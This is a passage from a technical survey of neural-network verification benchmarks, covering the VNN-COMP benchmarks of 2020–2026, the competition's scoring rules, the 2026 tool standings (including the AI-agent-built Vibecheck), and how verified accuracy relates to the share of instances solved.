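The remaining difference of 3.5 points is within the sampling error of a set of 100 images.

*PRIMA* reports that an early version of β-CROWN proved 46 of the 100 correctly classified images, which corresponds to about 37% when misclassified images are also counted. Wang and colleagues later reported 46.5% of the first 200 images. The tool had therefore probably improved by several percentage points, though the change of subset makes the two results look the same.

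On MNIST, the radius changed. Dathathri and colleagues reported a verified accuracy of 87.8% for CNN-A-Adv at ε = 0.1. Later papers test CNN-A-Adv at ε = 0.3, where β-CROWN reached 70.5% in 2021 and two versions of BICCOS reached 76.5%. The later figures are lower because the radius is larger. At 0.3, 76.5% is also the share of images that withstood PGD, so BICCOS decided every image in the sample. The later papers report 43.4% for SDP-FO at this radius, but the main results of Dathathri and colleagues include no MNIST figure at 0.3 to compare it with.

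The upper bound on how many images can be verified depends on the attack used to compute it. On CIFAR-10 ConvBig, 613 of the first 1,000 images withstood the attack in *PRIMA*, but only 550 withstood the one that Wang and colleagues used. β-CROWN's 516 proofs are 84% of the first number and 94% of the second. A paper can thus seem to close most of the gap by using a stronger attack, so the number of proofs is a better basis for comparing methods.

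A difference in input normalisation led to contradictory results on the ResNet. *PRIMA* reports 249 images proved robust, but only 248 withstood the attack in Wang and colleagues' test, and a sound verifier cannot prove more images robust than survive an attack on the same problem. Wang and colleagues explain that the earlier result used a different normalisation, and they obtained a corrected figure of 24.8% from PRIMA's developers.

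Results listed under the same network name may come from different networks. The SRI Lab's repository lists DeepPoly as proving 43% of the images robust on MNIST ConvBig at radius 0.3, while Wang and colleagues list 71.1% for the same method, network name and radius. The repository's figure covers only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 28 points. There were probably two networks called ConvBig, and the 43% may belong to the smaller one. The repository's network list gives ConvBig 48,064 neurons, which matches the layer sizes in Wang and colleagues' paper. *PRIMA* gives 34,688, which is exactly what the same layers produce without padding, the border of zeros that keeps a convolution's output from shrinking. An example elsewhere in the repository also mentions a ConvBig with up to 35,000 neurons. Publishing a checksum of the weight file with each result would show whether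 two results used the same network.

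## The VNN-COMP benchmarks from 2020 to 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition revises its benchmarks each time, whereas research suites keep the same networks for years. The early VNN-COMP image benchmarks were small enough for most tools of the time to handle. Later benchmarks have larger networks, new architectures and many properties that do not involve an ε-ball.

### The benchmarks year by year

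The 2020 competition used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, including three fully connected MNIST networks, two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks trained with COLT, and the OVAL team's CIFAR-10 networks, which were tested with a separate perturbation radius for each image.

Most of these networks were used again in 2021. The MNIST networks became mnistfc, the OVAL networks became oval21, and cifar2020 combined the two COLT networks with the larger ConvBig. The four new image benchmarks were eran, with two fully connected MNIST networks; cifar10_resnet, with residual networks; marabou-cifar10, with three convolutional networks; and verivital, with convolutional MNIST networks that include pooling layers. Pooling layers summarise each small patch of values by its average or maximum.

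In 2022 the networks became much larger, with residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and the 138-million-parameter VGGNet16. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab added two smaller residual networks. Müller and colleagues describe Carvana UNet, which applied ε-balls to image segmentation. Its networks classify each pixel as part of a car or not, and the property requires more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels to stay correctly classified at a radius of 1/255 or 3/255. ACAS Xu and cifar2020 ran that year but did not count towards the score.

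The 2023 competition added vision transformers (ViT) and binarised traffic-sign networks. VGGNet16 was the only 2022 image benchmark with ε-balls that still counted towards the score. The 2024 competition brought back CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with fewer networks, and added CORA and the safeNLP sentence classifiers.

The 2025 additions included MalBeWare, for malware classification, and ReluSplitter, which rewrites older instances to make them harder. Two other 2025 additions, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, test whether verifiers give correct answers. In 2026, VNN-COMP added Challenging Certified Training and four benchmarks written only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

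The table lists the main image benchmarks that use ε-balls, and MalBeWare, which probably uses them too. Radii are on the 0–1 scale. Sizes are parameter counts unless marked otherwise, and a dash marks a value missing from the competition's description.

| Years | Benchmark | Network | Size | Dataset | Radius | Training | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | mnistfc | Fully connected | 0.27M–0.53M | MNIST | 0.03, 0.05 | Standard | 90 |
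| 2020–22 | cifar2020 | Convolutional | 2.5M (ConvBig) | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | COLT, PGD | Up to 100 per network |
| 2020–22 | oval21 | Convolutional | 3,172–6,756 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | Per image | Wong and Kolter | 30 |
| 2021 | eran | Fully connected | 0.44M (ReLU network) | MNIST | 0.015, 0.012 | Standard | 72 |
| 2021 | cifar10_resnet | Residual | 7 and 11 layers | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 1/255 | PGD | 72 |
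| 2022 | SRI ResNet A and B | Residual | 11,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | Per image, at most 0.0035 | PGD, two strengths | 72 each |
| 2022, 2024–26 | CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5M–3.8M | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | CROWN-IBP and PGD | 74, later 200 |
| 2022, 2024–26 | TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6M | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CROWN-IBP and PGD | 24, later 200 |
| 2022–26 | VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138M | ImageNet | – | – | 18 |
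| 2023–26 | ViT | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | Mainly PGD | 200 |
| 2023–26 | Traffic signs | Binarised | 0.9M–1.8M | German signs | 1/255 to 15/255 | Standard | 45 |
| 2024–26 | CORA | Fully connected | 0.58M, 1.1M | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | – | Standard, IBP, set-based | 180 |
| 2025–26 | MalBeWare | Linear or convolutional | 0.1M–1.5M | Malware | – | – | 150 |
| 2026 | Challenging Certified Training | Convolutional | – | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 2/255, 8/255, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 60 |

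### mnistfc and eran

The VeriNet team at Imperial College London proposed mnistfc. Its networks have two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. The two-layer network has 784 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 268,800 weights and 522 biases, a total of 269,322 parameters.

The team drew 15 correctly classified test images and tested each on all three networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, which makes 90 instances. The timeout per instance was 2 minutes for the two-layer network and 5 minutes for the other two, so the set takes at most 30 × 2 + 60 × 5 = 360 minutes, the competition's six-hour limit.

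These 90 instances contain less information than 90 separate images would, because all of them depend on the same 15 digits.

In 2022 α,β-CROWN needed the commercial solver Gurobi for mnistfc, probably for the same mixed-integer programming that helped it on the small ERAN networks. The mnistfc networks have not been a separate benchmark since, but ReluSplitter still uses them as a starting point.

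The eran set of 2021 has one ReLU network and one sigmoid network, both trained in the ordinary way. The ReLU network has eight hidden layers of 200 neurons and a test radius of 0.015, the same as 8×200 in the ERAN research suite. The sigmoid network has a test radius of 0.012. Each network is tested on 36 images, with a time limit of 5 minutes per image.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Unlike a ReLU, which is linear once the sign of its input is fixed, it is not linear on any interval, so verifiers must handle it differently. For inputs from 0 to 2, the straight line joining the ends of the graph lies up to 0.041 below the curve. Halving the interval to [0, 1] reduces the gap to 0.007, and further splits shrink it without eliminating it. A verifier that only splits ReLUs by sign cannot split a sigmoid's input interval in this way.

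### cifar10_resnet and the SRI ResNets

The α,β-CROWN team proposed cifar10_resnet to encourage tools to support residual connections. ResNet-2B has two residual blocks, with five convolutional and two linear layers in total. ResNet-4B has four residual blocks, with nine convolutional and two linear layers. The team selected 48 images for ResNet-2B and 24 for ResNet-4B, with 5 minutes per image. It removed misclassified images and those on which PGD found a counterexample, but kept images that plain CROWN could verify.

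According to the accuracies that Bak and colleagues published for these networks, CROWN verifies about 49% of the images that withstand PGD for ResNet-2B and 33% for ResNet-4B. At these rates, about 32 of the 72 instances should be solvable without branch and bound.

The SRI ResNets of 2022 directly test the effect of training. Networks A and B have the same architecture, with three residual blocks, and were both trained adversarially, A against a weaker attack and B against a stronger one. Müller and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks varied the architecture but never allowed a direct comparison of training methods.

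For each image, the SRI team searched radii up to 0.005 for the smallest at which an attack succeeded, then multiplied it by 0.7 to get the test radius. The property is probably true at that radius, but it's false if the attack overestimated the critical radius by more than 43%. No test radius exceeds 0.0035, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

The method weakens the comparison between A and B. It adapts the radius to each network's robustness, so a more robust network gets larger balls. The percentage of instances solved therefore shows which network is easier to verify relative to its own robustness, not which is more robust at a common radius.

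### VGGNet16

The VGGNet16 benchmark tests whether verifiers can handle a well-known network at its original size. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it from VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million neurons. Each input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values.

Each property lets some of these values change and fixes the rest. The smallest property lets a single pixel change, and the largest lets the whole image change. In 2022 the largest had about 95,000 free values, because the competition's file parser could not handle a full ball, in which every value can change. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the extension to all 150,528 values.

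The number of input values that can change matters more than the size of the network. The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one input value affects only 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. In the second layer, it affects 25 × 64 = 1,600. All other neurons in these layers keep their original values, so a verifier can compute them once. The affected area grows in later layers, but those layers have fewer neurons. If the whole image can change, a verifier has to bound every neuron.

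Max pooling adds a further difficulty, since each pooling unit returns the largest of four values. In 2022 the nnenum team adapted its verifier by rewriting these units with ReLUs:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

This gives 1 + 2 = 3 when a = 3 and b = 1, and 3 + 0 = 3 when a = 1 and b = 3. Three such steps find the largest of four values. The rewriting is exact, but it adds ReLUs that can be unstable.

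Verifiers have handled the size well. In 2023 α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties, nnenum 14 and PyRAT 13. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Three other tools falsified one instance in 2023, but the 2026 properties may differ because the random seed determines which images and pixels the benchmark uses.

These results don't show that VGG-16 is robust at the usual radii, because the competition's description gives no radius and only some properties cover the whole image. Anyone citing the result should check the property files for both the radius and the number of free values.

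### Traffic signs

Mădălina Erașcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed the traffic-sign benchmark to bring binarised networks into the competition. The three networks distinguish 43 classes of German road signs and take images of 64 × 64, 48 × 48 and 30 × 30 pixels. The 64 × 64 and 48 × 48 networks use batch normalisation, which adds 2,368 and 832 real-valued parameters respectively to their binary ones.

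Erașcu and Postovan also tested the networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes that overlap with the German ones. The largest network correctly classified 96.45% of German signs, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs. The loss of accuracy comes from ordinary differences between the countries' signs, which an ε-ball around a German sign does not include.

Proofs are difficult because the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, can turn a tiny uncertainty into a large one. If a neuron's input lies between −0.001 and 0.001, a ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.001, but the sign function's output can be −1 or 1. Narrowing the input interval does not help as long as it includes both negative and positive values. If 20 such neurons feed into the next layer with weights of ±1, simple interval bounds only show that their weighted sum lies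 between −20 and 20.

In 2023 no tool proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN falsified 42, Marabou 19 and PyRAT 8, while NeuralSAT returned 35 incorrect results. The 42 counterexamples show that the networks are fragile. Each of the three networks is tested on three images, and each of these nine pairs has an instance at a radius of one brightness level. Only three instances in the whole benchmark remained undecided, so at least six of these nine had a counterexample at that radius. The networks may misclassify some of the images even without a perturbation, since the description of the selection procedure does not mention removing such images.

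α,β-CROWN found only 36 counterexamples in 2026. The organisers had stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted region, which may account for some of the difference, as may changes to the tool. In both years the benchmark measured how well tools find counterexamples without useful gradients, and hardly tested their ability to prove anything.

### MalBeWare

MalBeWare is a benchmark for verifying malware classifiers. It has been in the regular track since 2025, but Ladner and colleagues had received no description from its proposers. They list three networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, 50 property files and 150 instances, so each property probably applies to all three networks. The total time budget is 4.2 hours, or about 100 seconds per instance.

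The published sizes suggest that the MalBeWare networks are very simple. Their inputs have about 4,000 values, which fits a greyscale image of 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. Researchers often turn the bytes of a program into such an image, and Malimg, a common dataset of these images, has 25 malware families. A single linear layer from 4,096 inputs to 25 classes has 4,096 × 25 + 25 = 102,425 parameters, and the smallest MalBeWare network has 102,000. The largest has 1.5 million, which matches one convolutional layer of 16 filters followed by a linear layer.

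If the smallest network is indeed linear, verifying it takes one formula per wrong class. Let w_y and w_k be the weights of the correct class and a wrong one, and let m be the difference between their outputs at the original image. The smallest difference on the ε-ball, before clipping, is

m − ε · Σ |w_y,i − w_k,i|,

where the sum runs over all pixels i. Linear bounds such as CROWN's are exact here, so branch and bound has nothing to add. This would help explain why SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, solved 149 of the 150 instances in 2026. The result says little about malware detection in practice. An attacker has to keep the program working, so changing every byte slightly is usually impossible, while adding a large block of unused code is easy.

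### Properties without an ε-ball around an image

Several benchmarks use a box of permitted inputs that is not an ε-ball. ACAS Xu has fixed regions, which its developers derived from the meaning of the five inputs. One property covers every situation where the intruder is far away and much slower than the own aircraft, and it limits the score for "clear of conflict". These regions have no central input or correct label, and a region can cover a large part of the input space.

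Marco Casadio and colleagues built the safeNLP boxes from variants of questions in two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical queries. They created the variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase each question. An embedding model turned each variant into a point, and the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the points became the permitted region. The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

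Suppose three variants of a sentence lie at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.9) in two dimensions. The smallest box containing them runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second, so it permits more change in the second. The box also contains (0.3, 0.9), which may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample there would count in the competition even if no user could produce it. A proof for the box does not cover a new paraphrase that lies outside it.

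MetaRoom tests how robust classifiers of 20 kinds of indoor object are to camera movement. A typical property allows the camera to move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues computed the image for each position from a detailed three-dimensional scan, and the property file contains the lowest and highest value of every pixel. These limits allow each pixel to change independently, although the camera has only one degree of freedom. A proof therefore covers the whole movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

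The distribution-shift benchmark avoids this problem by putting the transformation into the network. A generative model takes an MNIST digit and a short code and produces a slanted version of the digit, which a classifier then labels. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are the original image and eight are the code. The property fixes the image and lets the code vary within a small ball. Its guarantee covers only the slanted digits that the generator can produce. A 2022 benchmark did the same for uneven lighting, with a radius of 0.06 on 16 lighting parameters instead of on the pixels.

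In some control benchmarks, the verifier checks a certificate, which is a function that proves a controller safe or stable. In cersyve, the certificate marks a set of safe states. The verifier has to show that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set. The inputs range over the entire bounded state space rather than a neighbourhood of one example.

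LSNC-ReLU concerns a small four-rotor drone and uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state an energy-like number. If V falls at every step, the drone settles at its target. Each property is that V falls on a random ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The 2024 version modelled the drone's motion with sines and cosines. The α,β-CROWN team later replaced this model with a small ReLU network so that more tools could take part. A proof then applies to the approximate motion, and its relevance to the real drone depends on how good the approximation is.

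Other benchmarks test relations between inputs and outputs. NN4Sys checks whether networks for databases and video streaming keep their errors within limits, and whether a larger input gives a larger output. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the benchmark's properties resemble local robustness, with 2 to 16 sensor readings varying by 5% to 40%, but the networks output a number instead of a class.

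### How many instances are ε-ball robustness

Of the 3,618 instances in 2026, 885 (24.5%) clearly test ε-ball robustness. An instance counts here if every input value can vary independently by up to the same ε around one given input, apart from clipping, and the predicted class must stay correct. The count treats CORA's input sets as ε-balls, although they are described only as "a given input set".

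| Kind of instance | Benchmarks | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-ball robustness | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, Challenging Certified Training, traffic signs | 885 | 24.5% |
| Partly or possibly ε-ball robustness | MalBeWare, ReluSplitter, Yolo, SoundnessBench, VGGNet16 | 420 | 11.6% |
| Boxes around paraphrases | safeNLP | 1,080 | 29.9% |
| Other properties | The remaining 18 benchmarks | 1,233 | 34.1% |

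The benchmarks in the second row are doubtful cases for different reasons. MalBeWare has no published description. ReluSplitter mixes rewritten image instances with ACAS Xu and lighting changes. Many VGGNet16 properties fix most of the image. Yolo perturbs an image but requires an object detector to keep at least one correct box around the object. SoundnessBench uses synthetic inputs. Counting all these benchmarks would raise the share to 36.1%.

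A tool's total number of solved instances is therefore a poor measure of its ability to verify image classifiers. safeNLP alone has more instances than the six clear ε-ball benchmarks together, and its networks have only 128 hidden ReLUs. A separate total for those six benchmarks is a better measure of how well a tool verifies image robustness.

### Proposals, votes and the two tracks

The organisers invite participation in February and discuss proposals publicly on GitHub from April to June. Teams submit their tools in mid-July, and the organisers present the results later that month. Some benchmarks, such as the traffic-sign and aerospace ones, came from proposers outside the verification field.

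Since 2024, the tool teams have voted on which benchmarks belong in the regular track. A benchmark enters if at least half of the participants vote for it. If it gets fewer votes but at least one, it goes into the extended track, which has its own ranking. Brix and colleagues list 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks for 2024. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 and 6 in 2026.

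Teams have an incentive to vote for benchmarks that their own tools support, but that incentive does not fully explain the 2026 vote. Traffic signs entered the regular track although only 3 of the 13 tools solved any of its instances, as did VGGNet16, for which only 4 tools solved any.

Two tables by Ladner and colleagues assign seven of the 2026 benchmarks to different tracks. The overview of network types puts ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs, ReluSplitter, LSNC-ReLU, Yolo and ml4acopf in the extended track, while the list of instance counts puts them in the regular track. The scores confirm the list of instance counts. A tool can earn at most 100 points per benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's 2,344 points in the regular track require at least 24 benchmarks. The overview's track labels match those Kaulen and colleagues gave for 2025, so they are probably left over from that year. The overview also gives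 Yolo the same 1 to 308 inputs as NN4Sys, although Yolo's images have 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values.

Tool authors vote on the benchmarks and also supply many of them. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, 13 came from teams that entered a tool in 2026, and seven of those came from the α,β-CROWN team. Stanley Bak and Konstantin Kaulen, who were organisers in 2026, both proposed benchmarks and entered tools.

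Having tool authors propose benchmarks is practical because they know which problems are slightly too hard for current tools and can produce files that other verifiers can read. It also gives a team more time with its own networks. In 2023 α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances of NN4Sys, which its team had helped create, while the next best tool solved 83. But teams don't always win on the benchmarks they propose. FastBATLLNN was built only for the special architecture in TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark by one of its developers, and two general-purpose tools matched its perfect score there in 2023. In 2026 CORA finished behind several other tools on the CORA benchmark.

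The dependence on competing teams is strongest for ε-ball robustness. The α,β-CROWN team built ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which supply 600 of the 885 clear instances in 2026, and other tool teams supplied 240. The remaining 45 come from traffic signs, the only one of the six benchmarks from outside the competing teams.

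## Running verifiers, scoring them and reading the results

VNN-COMP is the main source of results on these benchmarks. A tool's final score depends on the scoring rules and the choice of benchmarks, as well as on how good the tool is.

### How the competition runs a tool

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. In 2026 each team could choose among three that cost about the same:

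| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |

Ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine and three on the m5. The comparison is not neutral even though the machines cost the same. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that a verifier without a graphics processor can work on one instance per core, which may be more efficient than using all cores on one instance. The competition has no batch mode that would reward this yet, but Ladner and colleagues list one among their ideas for future years.

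Each team supplies scripts that install its tool, prepare an instance and run it. The organisers add some trivial networks and take each tool's shortest time on any instance as its startup overhead. They use this overhead to adjust the timeouts and appear to subtract it from the published times. For example, the 2026 results list 2.37 seconds for α,β-CROWN on the first ACAS Xu instance, but its overhead is 5.6 seconds, so a user would wait about 8 seconds.

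### From answers to a score

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and scale them:

benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (best tool's points).

A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

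On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 instances and Vibecheck 158, which gave them 1,600 and 1,580 points. Points are scaled so that the best tool scores 100, so Vibecheck scored 100 × 1,580/1,600 ≈ 98.8.

On ACAS Xu, three tools each solved all 186 instances and earned 1,860 points. nnenum gave 183 correct answers and one wrong one, for 1,680 points (1,830 − 150) and a score of 90.3. NeuralSAT also gave 183 correct answers but no wrong ones, and scored 98.4.

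The penalty is meant to discourage guessing. If a tool is right with probability p and the organisers detect every wrong answer, guessing gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a benchmark with fewer instances. Each of the 12 cersyve instances is worth 8.3 points of the final score, compared with 0.09 for each of the 1,080 safeNLP instances. A wrong answer lowers the score by 1.4 points on safeNLP and reduces the whole benchmark score to zero on cersyve. nnenum got three cersyve instances right and one wrong, which left it with −120 points before scaling and a benchmark score of zero.

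Wrong answers also decided third place in 2026. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench, and scored zero on both. If it had returned "unknown" on those 94 instances, it would have scored 89.2 and 50.9 on the two benchmarks. Its total would have been 1865.6 instead of 1725.5, ahead of PyRAT's 1813.6.

A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without solving every instance. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the traffic signs benchmark after solving 36 of 45 instances, and on Challenging Certified Training after solving 38 of 60. Scores from different years cannot be compared, because both the benchmarks and the best tool change.

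### How the rules have changed

The 2021 rules differed in three ways. A tool earned 1 point instead of 10 for a counterexample that simple random tests could also find. It lost 100 points for each wrong answer. The fastest tool on each instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1.

The competition now gives full points for every valid counterexample, which helps tools that are good at attacks but weak at proofs. On safeNLP in 2026, n2v, a new verifier from Vanderbilt University, scored 74.5 after finding 644 of the 662 known counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 known proofs. If all the counterexamples had counted as easy under the 2021 rule, n2v would have scored 46.6 (1,610 + 644 = 2,254 points, against 4,842 for the best tools).

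VNN-COMP raised the penalty for an incorrect result to 150 points after 2022. It had dropped the time bonus by 2025, so speed now affects the score only if a tool reaches the timeout. PyRAT proved the first ACAS Xu instance in 2.06 seconds and NNV took 98.3 seconds, but both earned 10 points. Comparing tools on speed therefore requires the published times for individual instances.

Small changes to the rules can alter the lower ranks. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues also calculated the results under an alternative scheme, in which NNV and nnenum swapped places.

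### The 2026 standings

The table lists the seven highest-scoring tools in the regular track. The last two columns count proofs and counterexamples on the 885 instances that clearly test ε-ball robustness, which come from six benchmarks.

| Tool | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | ε-ball proofs | ε-ball counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 441 | 245 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 422 | 232 |
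| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 263 | 203 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 307 | 200 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 173 | 129 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 21 | 119 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 216 | 195 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, where it solved all 245 instances and scored 600. Vibecheck followed with 574.0 and PyRAT with 478.0.

More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck in the regular track comes from the traffic signs benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, which accounts for 38.9 of the 65.4 points between them. The two tools were nearly equal on most other benchmarks.

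The lower ranks depend heavily on how many kinds of network a tool supports. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and it averaged 91 on the 11 benchmarks where it scored. NNV averaged only 60.5, but it scored on 19 benchmarks and finished two places higher. Bright matched or beat NNV on all 11 of its benchmarks, so it is the better choice for an ordinary ReLU classifier.

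The ranking also changes if only ε-ball instances count. NeuralSAT solved 507 of them and PyRAT solved 466, although PyRAT ranked above NeuralSAT in the final standings.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software that a person develops by telling an AI model in ordinary language what to build.

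According to its developers, Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (a more general way to represent sets of values), mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN. It runs branch and bound on the graphics processor, in a form they call "maybe new". The tool attempted every benchmark and gave no wrong answers in the regular track.

The same group's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, although it ran without a GPU and on fewer benchmarks. Most of the methods in Vibecheck were already in the literature, and α,β-CROWN's code is public. A programming agent can also test every change it makes automatically on the competition's benchmarks, which probably helped.

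Vibecheck's second place is strong evidence that an AI agent, directed by experts, can build a verifier close to the best in the field within months. It is weaker evidence of how well Vibecheck would perform on networks unlike those in the competition, because the developers could test on the public benchmarks throughout.

### Which benchmarks still separate the leading tools

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved 10 of the 24 regular benchmarks completely. These contain 1,804 instances, more than half of the track.

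| Result in 2026 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both solved every instance | ACAS Xu, cersyve, Collins RUL (remaining life of aircraft parts), distribution shift, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, ReluSplitter, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, TLLVerifyBench |
| Only α,β-CROWN solved every instance | MalBeWare, NN4Sys, VGGNet16 |
| Both solved the same number, but not all | cGAN (image generators), CORA, MetaRoom |
| They solved different numbers, and neither solved all | Challenging Certified Training, CIFAR-100, ml4acopf, SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet, traffic signs, ViT, Yolo |

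Some benchmarks in the first row still separate other tools. On LSNC-ReLU, the two leaders solved all 80 instances, but the next best tool solved 9. LinearizeNN is less useful for this, since nine tools solved all 60 instances.

The gaps in the last row vary in size:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
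| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Yolo | 72 | 66 | 64 |

On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved more instances but scored only 83.0, because its remaining answer was wrong.

Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 199 belong to the six ε-ball benchmarks, which make up only about a quarter of the track. ViT accounts for 77, followed by CIFAR-100 with 40 and CORA with 28. Almost all the properties that the best verifier now fails to solve are therefore about image robustness.

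### Instances solved and verified accuracy

Verified accuracy describes a network, while the share of instances solved describes a verifier and counts proofs and counterexamples alike.

α,β-CROWN solved exactly 80% of the instances on both CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs. On CIFAR-100 most of its answers were proofs, but on the traffic signs all of them were counterexamples. Reading the second 80% as a measure of robustness would turn the result upside down.

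If a sample is unfiltered and a paper lists proofs and counterexamples separately, either figure can be calculated from those counts. Filtering breaks the connection. Suppose that an author draws 1,000 random test images for each of three networks and builds a benchmark from the 150 that neither PGD nor CROWN can decide:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 200 | 200 | 200 |
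| Falsified by PGD | 300 | 600 | 255 |
| Proved by CROWN | 350 | 50 | 395 |
| Undecided, so in the benchmark | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, proved by branch and bound | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Instances solved | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Verified accuracy | 41% | 11% | 41% |

A and B have the same share of instances solved but very different verified accuracies. A and C have the same verified accuracy, although the verifier solved four times as large a share of instances on A's benchmark. Calculating one figure from the other requires the counts in the upper rows, which many papers leave out.

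The percentage of instances proved is even harder to interpret when a benchmark mixes networks. α,β-CROWN proved 45% of the instances in Challenging Certified Training, but those instances come from six networks, and the 45% does not estimate the verified accuracy of any one of them.

### Do the rankings hold on other networks?

König and three co-authors ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and found that no single verifier dominated. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

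*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives detailed results for the same experiment, which used 100 images per network, a one-hour limit per query and each tool's default settings. The main analysis uses a radius of 0.012, or about three brightness levels out of 255.

The table shows results for the three verifiers that use graphics processors, on 2,500 instances per dataset from plain ReLU networks. "Only this tool" counts the instances that the tool solved and the other two did not, which König calls the marginal contribution.

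| Verifier | MNIST solved | Only this tool | CIFAR-10 solved | Only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB (OVAL team) | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

α,β-CROWN was best on MNIST, yet removing it from the set would lose nothing, since every instance it solved was also solved by one of the others. BaDNB was last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10.

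Marginal contribution can be misleading when two verifiers are alike. If two verifiers solve the same 100 instances, each has a marginal contribution of zero, although a user needs one of them to solve those instances. König therefore also calculates the Shapley value, which averages a verifier's contribution over every order of adding the verifiers to a set. In this example, each verifier contributes 100 if added first and 0 if added second, so its Shapley value is 50. On the MNIST networks above, α,β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value, 966, ahead of MN-BaB with 903.

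BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 is probably due more to software than to algorithms. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one of the three tools solved, α,β-CROWN failed on 536. Counted as 3,600 seconds each, those failures alone would bring its average over the 2,364 instances to 816 seconds. The reported average is 814, so α,β-CROWN must have solved the others almost immediately. The thesis attributes many of α,β-CROWN's failures to errors, most of them undefined. Errors matter to a user as much as weak bounds do, but they are not evidence that BaDNB has better bounds.

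Most of the CIFAR-10 instances were also non-robust, since 2,262 of the 2,364 answers were sat. In a separate comparison that counted only proofs, BaDNB had 86 and α,β-CROWN had 61. These numbers are too small to rank the tools' proof methods with confidence.

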